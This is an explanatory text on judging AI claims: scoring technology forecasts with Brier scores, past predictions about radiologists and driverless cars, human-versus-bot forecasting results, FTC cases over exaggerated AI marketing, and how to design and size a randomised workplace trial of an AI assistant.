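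As with machine translation, people choose these precedents with hindsight. In the early years, a technology with a delayed payoff and one with no payoff look the same in productivity statistics. Someone who thinks AI's payoff is delayed needs evidence from firms that have already reorganised.

National figures do not yet strongly support either side. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. American productivity growth has picked up recently, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI.

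GDP growth can mislead here, because building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone finds the AI useful. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that the construction has raised American GDP by only about 0.3% so far, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

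Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity over the next decade differ widely, even when economists use the same method. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two forecasts from 2024 that use the same formula with different assumptions. Acemoglu's puts the gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years. The other, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, puts it at 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, which adds up to between 0.7% and 13% over the decade. The top of that range is about 20 times Acemoglu's figure.

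The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed gave a date for the late gains, predicting that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the three years to the end of 2028. A much smaller gain by then would weaken the case for waiting, and a much larger one would mean the executives had been too cautious.

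## How to score a technology forecast

The executives gave a number and a date for AI's effect on productivity, so anyone can check later whether they were right. Most predictions about AI are too vague to check. Where people have scored forecasts, enthusiasts expected AI to transform jobs and industries much sooner than it did, while sceptics and many careful forecasters underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve.

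### Turning a prediction into a scorable forecast

A scorable forecast has four parts:

1. **An event** that people who disagree about AI would still recognise if it happened.
2. **A date** by which it should happen.
3. **A source** that will settle the question.
4. **A probability** that it will happen.

Gartner (2025) predicted in June that companies would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Of the four parts, Gartner fully supplied only the date.

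Gartner did not define "project" or "canceled" in its announcement, so it is unclear exactly what it forecast. Gartner thought most of the projects were early experiments, and a company that ends a three-month experiment on schedule may not think it has cancelled anything. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents really did, and it is unclear whether a project built on a relabelled chatbot counts.

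The result could depend on which projects we count. Say companies had 1,000 agent projects in June 2025 and cancel 450 of them by the end of 2027. That is 45%, and Gartner is right. But if we also count 4,000 projects started in the meantime, 600 of which are cancelled, the total is 1,050 out of 5,000, or 21%, and Gartner is wrong.

Gartner didn't name a source for checking whether its forecast came true. Companies don't publish lists of their abandoned projects, so the most likely source is a survey by Gartner itself. The poll cited in its announcement covered 3,412 people who had attended a webinar, and they were probably more interested in AI agents than most managers are.

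Gartner gave no probability either. Being wrong would hardly count against it if it thought the forecast was 55% likely to come true, but would be a serious mistake if it thought 95%. Readers also need to know how often companies cancel other software projects to judge whether 40% is high.

A scorable version might read: "By 31 December 2027, companies will have ended more than 40% of the agent projects they were running in June 2025 without putting the agent into regular use, according to an independent survey of 500 large firms. Probability: 70%." The survey would still need a definition of "regular use," such as weekly use by people outside the project team.

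Gartner's other forecasts about agents have similar gaps. It predicted in the same announcement that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, but nobody counts those decisions. It also predicted that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Either Gartner became much more optimistic in those two months, or it counts the two kinds of software differently. Anyone scoring the 40% forecast, which falls due this month, has to find out which.

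Sceptics can be just as vague. In January 2024 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that there "may be yet another AI winter" soon (Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). Spending on AI has grown enormously since then, but that doesn't prove him wrong, because he said "may" and gave no date.

Anyone who rewrites another person's prediction can cheat by making an opponent's claim more extreme or a friend's claim safer. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, recommend looking for the most reasonable checkable version. Ideally, the forecaster would agree to the new wording before the result is known.

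### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster can get a first probability from the base rate. If about one in five comparable promises came true on time, she starts at 20% and then adjusts for how the new promise differs.

A forecaster is well **calibrated** if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. You can't judge calibration from a hit rate alone. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review, puts its own hit rate at 53% across 59 predictions since 2018. That would be a well-calibrated record if the forecaster had been about 50% sure of each prediction, but a poor one if she had been 90% sure.

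Calibration alone isn't enough. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated, as Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out, but has told nobody anything useful. The **Brier score** rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

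Imagine that vendors promise five breakthroughs by the end of next year. An enthusiast gives each one a probability of 0.9, a sceptic gives each 0.1, and a forecaster who relies on the base rate gives each 0.2. If one happens, the enthusiast is off by 0.1 once and by 0.9 four times, so her score is (0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/5 = 0.65. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Breakthroughs that happen | Enthusiast (0.9) | Sceptic (0.1) | Base-rate forecaster (0.2) |
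|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Two | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Three | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Five forecasts are too few to show who forecasts best. Even if each breakthrough really has a 20% chance, independently of the others, the base-rate forecaster gets the best score only about 61% of the time. The sceptic beats her 33% of the time, when none of the breakthroughs happens, and the enthusiast beats her the other 6%. A commentator who was right about the last three AI products may have been lucky.

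The Brier score also gives people a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes something is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.30 if she says 100%.

Brier scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions. Someone who forecasts whether it will rain in the Sahara will score better than someone who forecasts elections, whatever their skill. For scale, *AI forecasting in 2026* gives scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on a leaderboard run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Most **superforecasters** earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

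### What studies of past forecasts found

Old forecasts are hard to score. Muehlhauser searched for evidence on forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that many were too vague and that forecasters hardly ever gave probabilities. For instance, forecasters in 1964 expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

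In the best-known attempt at scoring, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared forecasts with what later happened and tested nine features that might explain accuracy, such as the type of publication. Only the forecasting method and the time range mattered. Forecasts based on measured trends were more accurate than those based on judgment, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Expert forecasts were best for predicting whether something would happen, while trend-based forecasts were best for predicting when. Forecasters overestimated the time needed as often as they underestimated it, so technology forecasts are not generally too optimistic about timing.

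According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), that project verified 310 forecasts. In a larger follow-up, researchers verified 1,055, fewer than half of the 2,279 they had extracted from 300 documents. If it is easier to confirm that something happened than that it didn't, successes may be over-represented among the verified forecasts.

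Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of all the forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of those about technology.

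Forecasts from measured trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from experts 16%. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. Its contributors expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although armies had used one, the bazooka, since 1942. The 16% may reflect the weaknesses of that report more than those of experts in general.

Computing has been easier to forecast than most fields. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that two futurists had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computers and communication had. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain why. One possible reason is that chip speed and price followed a steady trend for decades.

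For AI, people often cite Armstrong and Sotala, who examined 95 predictions of when machines would match human thinking. Many placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. The paper's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. One column recorded whether people justified a prediction by expert authority or in some other way, and Armstrong and Sotala treated it as a record of who was an expert. Some people, including Brooks, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala both accept the correction.

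Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Of those from researchers working on human-level AI, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. These differences don't show which group is more accurate, because many of the predicted dates haven't arrived. People who choose to work on human-level AI probably already thought it was close. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) raises the same objection to surveys about AI timelines, since the people who answer them tend to take the subject seriously.

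None of these studies settles whether experts forecast better than amateurs, but they support using a measured trend, where one exists, to predict when something will happen.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

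Both periods are now over, and hospitals still employ radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report from August 2026 which found that AI had transformed the job but not eliminated it. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places.

Hinton's remark combined a forecast about capability with one about adoption. The capability forecast was partly right. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 80,000 women, which reported its first results in 2023, radiologists who read breast scans with AI support found at least as many cancers as those without it and did 44% less reading. But the trial covered only one kind of scan and tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone.

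The adoption forecast was wrong because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. If reading takes 40% of their time and AI cuts that time by 44%, a hospital needs about 18% fewer radiologists for the same number of patients. If its workload then grows by 4% a year, after five years it needs as many radiologists as it did originally.

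In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The first two points are fair, but his advice to stop training radiologists depended on the timing. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a hospital that stopped taking trainees in 2017 would have had no newly qualified radiologists from 2022, when it still needed them. Even Mullins's lenient rule would have allowed a five-year forecast to be only 18 months late. The State of AI Report counts its own premature predictions as misses, because it holds that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

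### Driverless cars

Car and technology companies made many dated promises in the 2010s:

| Promise | What had happened by the date |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | By 2017 Google's sister company Waymo was giving rides to selected people in Phoenix, usually with a safety driver |
| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels will carry paying passengers in 2021 | No such service. Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, the next year |
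| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | No robotaxis |

Waymo began offering the public rides without safety drivers in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Someone who concluded in 2020 that cars would never drive themselves was wrong too. But Uber, which mostly uses human drivers, arranges well over 200 million trips a week worldwide, so driverless cars have replaced very few human-driven trips.

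Other companies fell behind. General Motors suspended its Cruise taxis in late 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and closed the service a year later. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) ranks Amazon's Zoox a distant second to Waymo and calls Tesla's service a facade.

People still dispute what counts as driverless. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked the streets. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks labels predictions "hemming and hawing" when they seem to have come true only because companies don't disclose the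 people who help. A forecaster can avoid this dispute by defining the event in advance, for example as a ride with nobody at the wheel and nobody steering remotely.

Brooks has a better method than most commentators. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. The first review, *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), reprinted them unedited next to what had happened. He now thinks they have held up well but were slightly too optimistic, although people considered him a pessimist in 2018.

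He also judges his own forecasts, which helps him in close cases. For example, he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023. He counts this forecast as a success because people generally accepted language models that year, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Forecasters can avoid much of this confusion by separating the stages of a technology's development. New Space Economy distinguishes technical feasibility, a working prototype, use in real operations, commercial adoption and a large economic effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology has an 80% chance of working by a certain date and, if it works, a 25% chance of being widely used by then. The forecaster should give wide use by that date a 20% chance. Brin, Ford and Musk all gave dates for use, which depends on regulators, costs and customers as well as on the technology.

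### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts of AI's benchmark scores have often been wrong in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how well the best models would do by June 2025 on three benchmarks. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared the answers with the results:

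| Benchmark | Probability experts gave to the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Treating these as three yes-or-no forecasts gives Brier scores of about 0.50 for the experts and 0.77 for the superforecasters. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The scores make these forecasters look worse than they are in general, because all three benchmarks depend on the same underlying progress, so one mistake counts three times. But the superforecasters' skill at predicting political events evidently didn't carry over to AI benchmarks.

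They had also put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In another study by the institute, most biosecurity experts expected AI to cross a certain threshold only by 2030, but AI had done so by early 2025.

Forecasters may have relied too much on the assumption that things rarely change. Metaculus, a forecasting website, tells the AI systems it tests that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for predicting whether a president will resign. But when a benchmark score has been rising every few months, the status quo is that it keeps rising, and a forecaster who expects it to stop needs a reason. Fye and colleagues' finding about measured trends is consistent with this.

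The institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. Two of the questions concerned METR's time horizons, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%:

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
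| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

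In 2022 superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts, but by 2026 they expected faster progress on this benchmark than the experts did. They have also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 more than the experts have. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found a similar shift among well-known forecasters of **artificial general intelligence** (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all human mental work. Only one of them moved his date earlier in 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should make that revision now.

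The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the median year if that happens. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), though it is easy to misread as 50%. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with 2047 as the median year. The institute defines AGI strictly, as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

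The panel will settle the question by vote. This is better than having no source, but panellists are then forecasting one another's opinions as well as AI's progress. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three descriptions of AI progress, then wrongly reported the answers as the probability of each. Someone who is sure that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" may think there is almost no chance of rapid progress. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

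### People against bots

AI systems now make forecasts, another task at which they have improved quickly. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best forecasting bots. Both teams answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

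*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. If the teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one more than nine times out of ten, but the sample is too small to prove that they are equal. For the 99 questions in the spring comparison, Metaculus put the 95% interval at −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a modest lead.

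In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, and all 274 together scored −12.08, so averaging many weak forecasts worked less well than averaging a few good ones.

These results have changed some minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew the view he had held a year earlier, that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but his reversal fits Metaculus's figures.

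A claim that AI has matched the best people also depends on the baseline. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed on its own benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. Forecasters receive that price before they answer. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters with enough settled market questions scored worse than they would have by copying the price. After he allowed for the number of forecasters he had tested, none clearly beat the price, including the superforecasters' median. On those questions, two forecasters can score the same because both stayed close to the price.

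Before paying for an expert or a bot, a manager can use the same check and ask whether their past forecasts beat a market price, a simple trend or a base rate on the same questions. The Metaculus questions settle within months, so a bot's record on them is a reasonable guide to how well it will forecast next quarter's sales, but not to how well it will forecast when AGI will arrive.

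## How to test a productivity claim at work

A manager can learn a lot about a productivity claim by asking how the vendor got its number, and more by running a trial on her own team's work. In an invented example, a vendor tells the manager of 20 claims assessors at an insurance company that "teams are 40% faster" with its AI assistant. The assessors visit damaged homes and write reports, which the assistant drafts from their notes.

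### Reading someone else's claim

"40% faster" is ambiguous. If teams spend 40% less time on each report, they write 1.67 times as many per hour. If they write 40% more reports per hour, they spend only 29% less time on each. Once the manager knows which the vendor means, she can ask seven questions:

| Question | An answer that supports the claim | An answer that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Who measured it? | Software that logged every report | Users, who guessed how much time they saved |
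| Faster than what? | Similar teams that chance left without the tool | The same teams a year earlier |
| Which outcome? | Time until a supervisor accepts the report | Time until the first draft exists |
| Which users and tasks? | Ordinary staff, on every claim that came in | Volunteers, on simple claims |
| Which model, and when? | The model on sale now | A model that the vendor has since replaced |
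| What did the vendor leave out? | Nothing, not even abandoned reports | Customers who cancelled in the first month |
| Who paid? | Someone who would have published a bad result too | The vendor, which could choose what to publish |

Microsoft's advertising for its Copilot office assistant shows why it matters what a study measured. Microsoft's website stated that "67%, 70%, and 75% of users say they are more productive" after six, ten and more than ten weeks. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) reports that the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, decided that the study behind the claim showed a perception of productivity and was a poor fit for an objective claim. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose what it was based on. Microsoft disagreed with parts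 of the decision but agreed to follow it.

Percentages like these can also rise because people drop out. Suppose 100 people try a tool and 67 of them say after six weeks that it makes them more productive. If 10 of the other 33 then stop using it, 67 of the remaining 90 users, or 74%, will say so a month later, although nobody has changed their mind. The increase in Microsoft's figures may instead reflect real learning, and a buyer could check by asking how many people answered each time.

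### What advertising law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. Its policy for advertisers (FTC, 1984) requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that advertises "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. Evidence collected later may persuade the FTC not to sue, but it does not excuse the company for having had none. So a vendor that advertises "40% faster" to American customers should already have its evidence, and the manager can reasonably ask to see it.

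In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against five companies. Three sold online shops that AI would supposedly make profitable. A fourth, Rytr, sold a tool that wrote fake customer reviews. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025. The fifth, DoNotPay, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, DoNotPay employed no lawyers and had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. It agreed to pay $193,000.

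The case against Workado, a company that sold software for detecting AI-written text, is more useful to a buyer because it includes test results. Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector was 98.3% accurate and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. The complaint, FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, explains that Workado had not built the model behind it. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They had trained it on summaries of academic papers, half by people and half by ChatGPT, and had published their test results:

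| Figure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Workado's advertised accuracy, for any text | 98.3% |
| Best test result on a mix of human and AI text that was not academic | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written, non-academic texts that the model recognised | 53.2% |

Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy, but Workado had never tested the detector on that. It took the accuracy figure from the students' tests on academic text. The students' results were public, so a buyer who had asked which users and tasks the figure covered would have found the problem.

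The FTC was also selective in how it reported the detector's accuracy. In its press release, it gave 53% as the accuracy on general text and called the detector "no better than a coin toss", but 53% is the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught. On a mixture of human and AI text, it was right up to 74.5% of the time, which is somewhat better than the 53% figure suggested but still much worse than advertised.

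In August 2025 the FTC approved a final order that bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and that Workado must post a description of it on the product's web page. A manager can ask any vendor for a similar description of its evidence.

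Business customers have the same protection as consumers. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the FTC has brought 13 cases about exaggerated AI claims since 2024, and seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. In the thirteenth case, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations near smart devices and aim advertisements at the speakers. The FTC alleged that they had no such tool and were reselling email lists. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring the three firms to pay a total of $930,000.

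A buyer should not count on getting money back. The start-up Air AI claimed that its software could replace human customer service staff. Its settlement with the FTC includes a judgment of $18 million, but the company and its owners have to pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the full amount. The FTC has also concentrated on claims that were false or had no proper evidence behind them. None of the cases above was about the size of a real time saving, such as whether it was 40% or 15%.

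The National Advertising Division examines the evidence behind advertising claims, although its decisions are not legally binding. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) lists productivity claims based on users' perceptions among the faults the division repeatedly finds. In August 2026, the division ruled on SafelyYou, which sells an AI system that detects falls in care homes. According to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, SafelyYou had analysed more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 homes. The division still rejected the claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls", because SafelyYou had acknowledged in its own report that its data could not establish causation. It accepted the claim that falls dropped by 40% "in the senior living communities we serve".

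The accepted claim is accurate as advertising, but it is a weak predictor of the next customer's results. A care home that buys a fall detector may also hire more night staff that year, and the 40% would include the effect of the extra staff. Our manager's vendor could likewise have honest, well-documented evidence for "40% faster" and still be wrong about how much its assistant would help her team.

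### Running a trial

She can find out by running a randomised trial on her own team's work. The vendor's word alone is almost no evidence, because the vendor would be about as likely to make the claim if it were false. The trial takes five steps.

**The test should measure an outcome that matters.** The company needs reports that a supervisor accepts, so the manager times each report from when an assessor starts it until the supervisor accepts it, including checks and corrections. The number of drafts would be a bad measure because the assistant can produce drafts that nobody needs.

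For a month before the trial, the assessors record a baseline by logging how long each report takes. The log shows how much the times vary, which determines how many reports the trial needs. The assessors also estimate each report's time before they know whether they can use the assistant, as the developers in METR's study did. An imprecise time sheet distorts the results less if the whole team uses the same one with and without the assistant.

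**What to randomise.** The manager needs the fewest reports if she randomly decides, for each report, whether the assessor may use the assistant, because she can then compare each assessor's reports written with and without it. Assessors must register each report before that decision, or they may hold back the ones they would hate to write by hand. If the assistant changes how people work on all their reports, for example by giving them phrases they reuse, she should randomise people instead. If it changes work that people share, such as supervisors' reviews, she should randomise whole teams.

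Writing reports faster isn't a gain if the reports are worse, so supervisors score them against a written checklist without knowing which ones the assistant drafted. Because AI writing can be recognisable, the manager removes formatting that gives it away and asks the supervisors to guess which reports the assistant drafted. If they guess right much more than half the time, their scores may reflect their opinion of AI.

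**Fixing the analysis beforehand.** Before the first report, she writes down the main outcome, the number of reports, the date of the analysis and how she will handle unfinished work. She does not stop as soon as the result looks good. If the tool has no effect and she tests the data at five evenly spaced points, she has about a 14% chance of at least one statistically significant result, compared with 5% if she tests once.

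METR's first trial shows how much the choice of analysis can change a result. The 19% slowdown grew to 42% when Becker and colleagues looked only at developers who had finished all their tasks without AI. A critic of AI who could choose between the analyses after seeing the results could have reported the larger figure.

The plan should also say that every report stays in the group it was randomly assigned to. Suppose assessors give up on the assistant when a claim is complicated and write those reports by hand. Moving those reports to the "no AI" group would take slow reports out of one group and add them to the other, making the assistant look faster than it is. For the same reason, a checklist from Maastricht University (2021) recommends that the analysis include people who drop out. In METR's trial, developers did not use AI on about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, and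 METR still counted those tasks in the AI group.

### How many tasks a trial needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave a rule that is simple enough to memorise:

n = 16 × s² / d²

Here n is the number of tasks in each group, s is the standard deviation (a measure of how much the times vary) and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no difference.

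The 16 comes from those two percentages. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of s × √(2/n). To get a significant result 80% of the time, the true difference, d, must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving d = 2.8 × s × √(2/n) for n gives 15.7 × s²/d², which Lehr rounded to 16.

Task times are lopsided, since a few reports take all day and none takes less than zero minutes. The manager should therefore work with the natural logarithm of the time, on which a percentage change becomes a fixed difference. Suppose her baseline gives a standard deviation of 0.8 on this scale. If the middle report takes 90 minutes, about two-thirds of reports then take between 40 minutes and three hours 20 minutes. The rule gives these numbers:

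| Change in time per report | Difference on the log scale | Reports needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% less | 0.51 | 40 |
| 29% less (40% more reports per hour) | 0.34 | 90 |
| 20% less | 0.22 | 205 |
| 20% more | 0.18 | 310 |
| 10% less | 0.11 | 920 |

A 20% slowdown takes more reports to detect than a 20% speedup because logarithms measure ratios, and going from 100 minutes to 80 is a larger ratio (1.25) than going from 100 to 120 (1.2). A manager who wants to detect a 20% change in either direction should plan for 310 reports in each group.

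If the vendor's claim of a 40% cut in time is true, 80 reports are enough to detect it. But many trials have found cuts closer to 20%, which would take 410 reports to detect, or about six weeks if the assessors write 300 a month.

Good forecasts reduce the number of reports a trial needs. If the assessors' estimates correlate with the actual log times at 0.6, about the same as the developers' forecasts in METR's study, the analysis can use the estimates to remove 36% of the variance. The trial then needs about 130 reports in each group instead of 205.

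All these figures are rough, because s is itself an estimate. *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, a set of notes on such calculations, gives an example where the rule yields 64 people per group, but modest uncertainty about the inputs makes the answer range from about 30 to 160. The notes also give 29 people per group as enough to detect a 20% cut when measurements vary by only 30% around the average, but office work usually varies more than that.

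#### What a ten-person pilot can detect

Many firms try a tool on ten people first. To find out what such a pilot can detect, the manager can turn the rule round:

d = 4 × s / √n

If five people each write one report with the assistant and five write one without it, n is 5 and d is 1.43, so the pilot could reliably detect an effect only if the assistant cut the time by at least 76%. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because Lehr's rule slightly underestimates the number of people needed when groups are very small.

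If the ten people write eight reports each, and each report is randomly assigned to be written with or without the assistant, n is 40 and d is 0.51. The pilot can then detect a cut of 40%, which is enough to test the vendor's claim. But if the assistant cuts the time by 20%, the pilot has only about a 24% chance of a significant result. The pilot is too small to detect a cut of that size reliably, and the manager would probably conclude that the assistant doesn't help.

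A significant result would also mislead her. With 40 reports in each group, a measured speedup is statistically significant only if it is at least 30%. So if the true speedup is 20%, every pilot with a significant result overstates it by at least half. If a vendor runs many small pilots and publishes only the significant ones, all the published figures will be too high, even if nobody has cheated. *How big a sample do I need?* simulates an effect of about this size relative to the spread. With groups of 10 or 20, the results overlap heavily with results from groups with no effect, and the overlap almost disappears only at about 320 per group.

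Small pilots are also weak evidence of safety. Another rule in *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* is that when something hasn't happened in n attempts, its rate is probably below 3/n. If supervisors find no serious errors in 40 AI-drafted reports, the true rate could still be as high as 7.5%. After 205 reports without one, the limit is about 1.5%.

A ten-person pilot is still worth running to learn how much the times vary, whether people fill in the log, and which claims the assistant handles badly.

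#### What it costs to randomise people

The numbers above assume that each report is randomly assigned to be written with or without AI. If people are randomly assigned instead, the trial has to be much larger, because some assessors are consistently faster than others. If such differences account for a fifth of the variation in log time and each person writes 20 reports, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as many reports. To detect a 20% cut in time, the manager would need about 100 assessors instead of 21. Comparing each assessor's times with their own times from before the trial avoids much of this increase.

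### When people will not work without AI

A trial is harder to run once people depend on the tool, as METR found in its follow-up. Several other designs let people keep using AI, or ask them to stop only briefly.

In a **staggered rollout**, everyone gets the tool, but in a random order. For example, ten of the assessors get the assistant in March and the other ten in May, and the manager compares the two groups in March and April. People accept this easily, because a firm often can't train everyone at once anyway. But it works only if people don't have the tool yet, and the comparison ends when the last group gets it, so she can't measure benefits that take a year to appear. Randomising people rather than reports also makes small effects harder to detect. Each group writes 300 reports in two months, which would be enough to detect a 17% cut if reports were randomised. With people randomised,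 she could detect only a cut of about 38% or more, unless she uses the baseline.

In **randomised encouragement**, everyone can choose whether to use the tool, but a randomly chosen group gets something that makes use more likely, such as a half-day of training. For example, assessors might use the assistant on 50% of reports without the training and 70% with it, and the trained group might take 4% less time on average. Only the extra 20 percentage points of use could have caused that difference, so the assistant would have cut the time on those reports by about 20% (4% divided by 0.2).

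This method is less precise because the trial has to detect an effect a fifth as large. That requires 25 times as many reports, or about 5,100 in each group, which would take the 20 assessors almost three years. The result also applies only to people whom the training persuaded to use the assistant, not to enthusiasts who would have used it anyway. And if the training teaches people to write better reports by hand, the calculation counts that improvement as an effect of the assistant.

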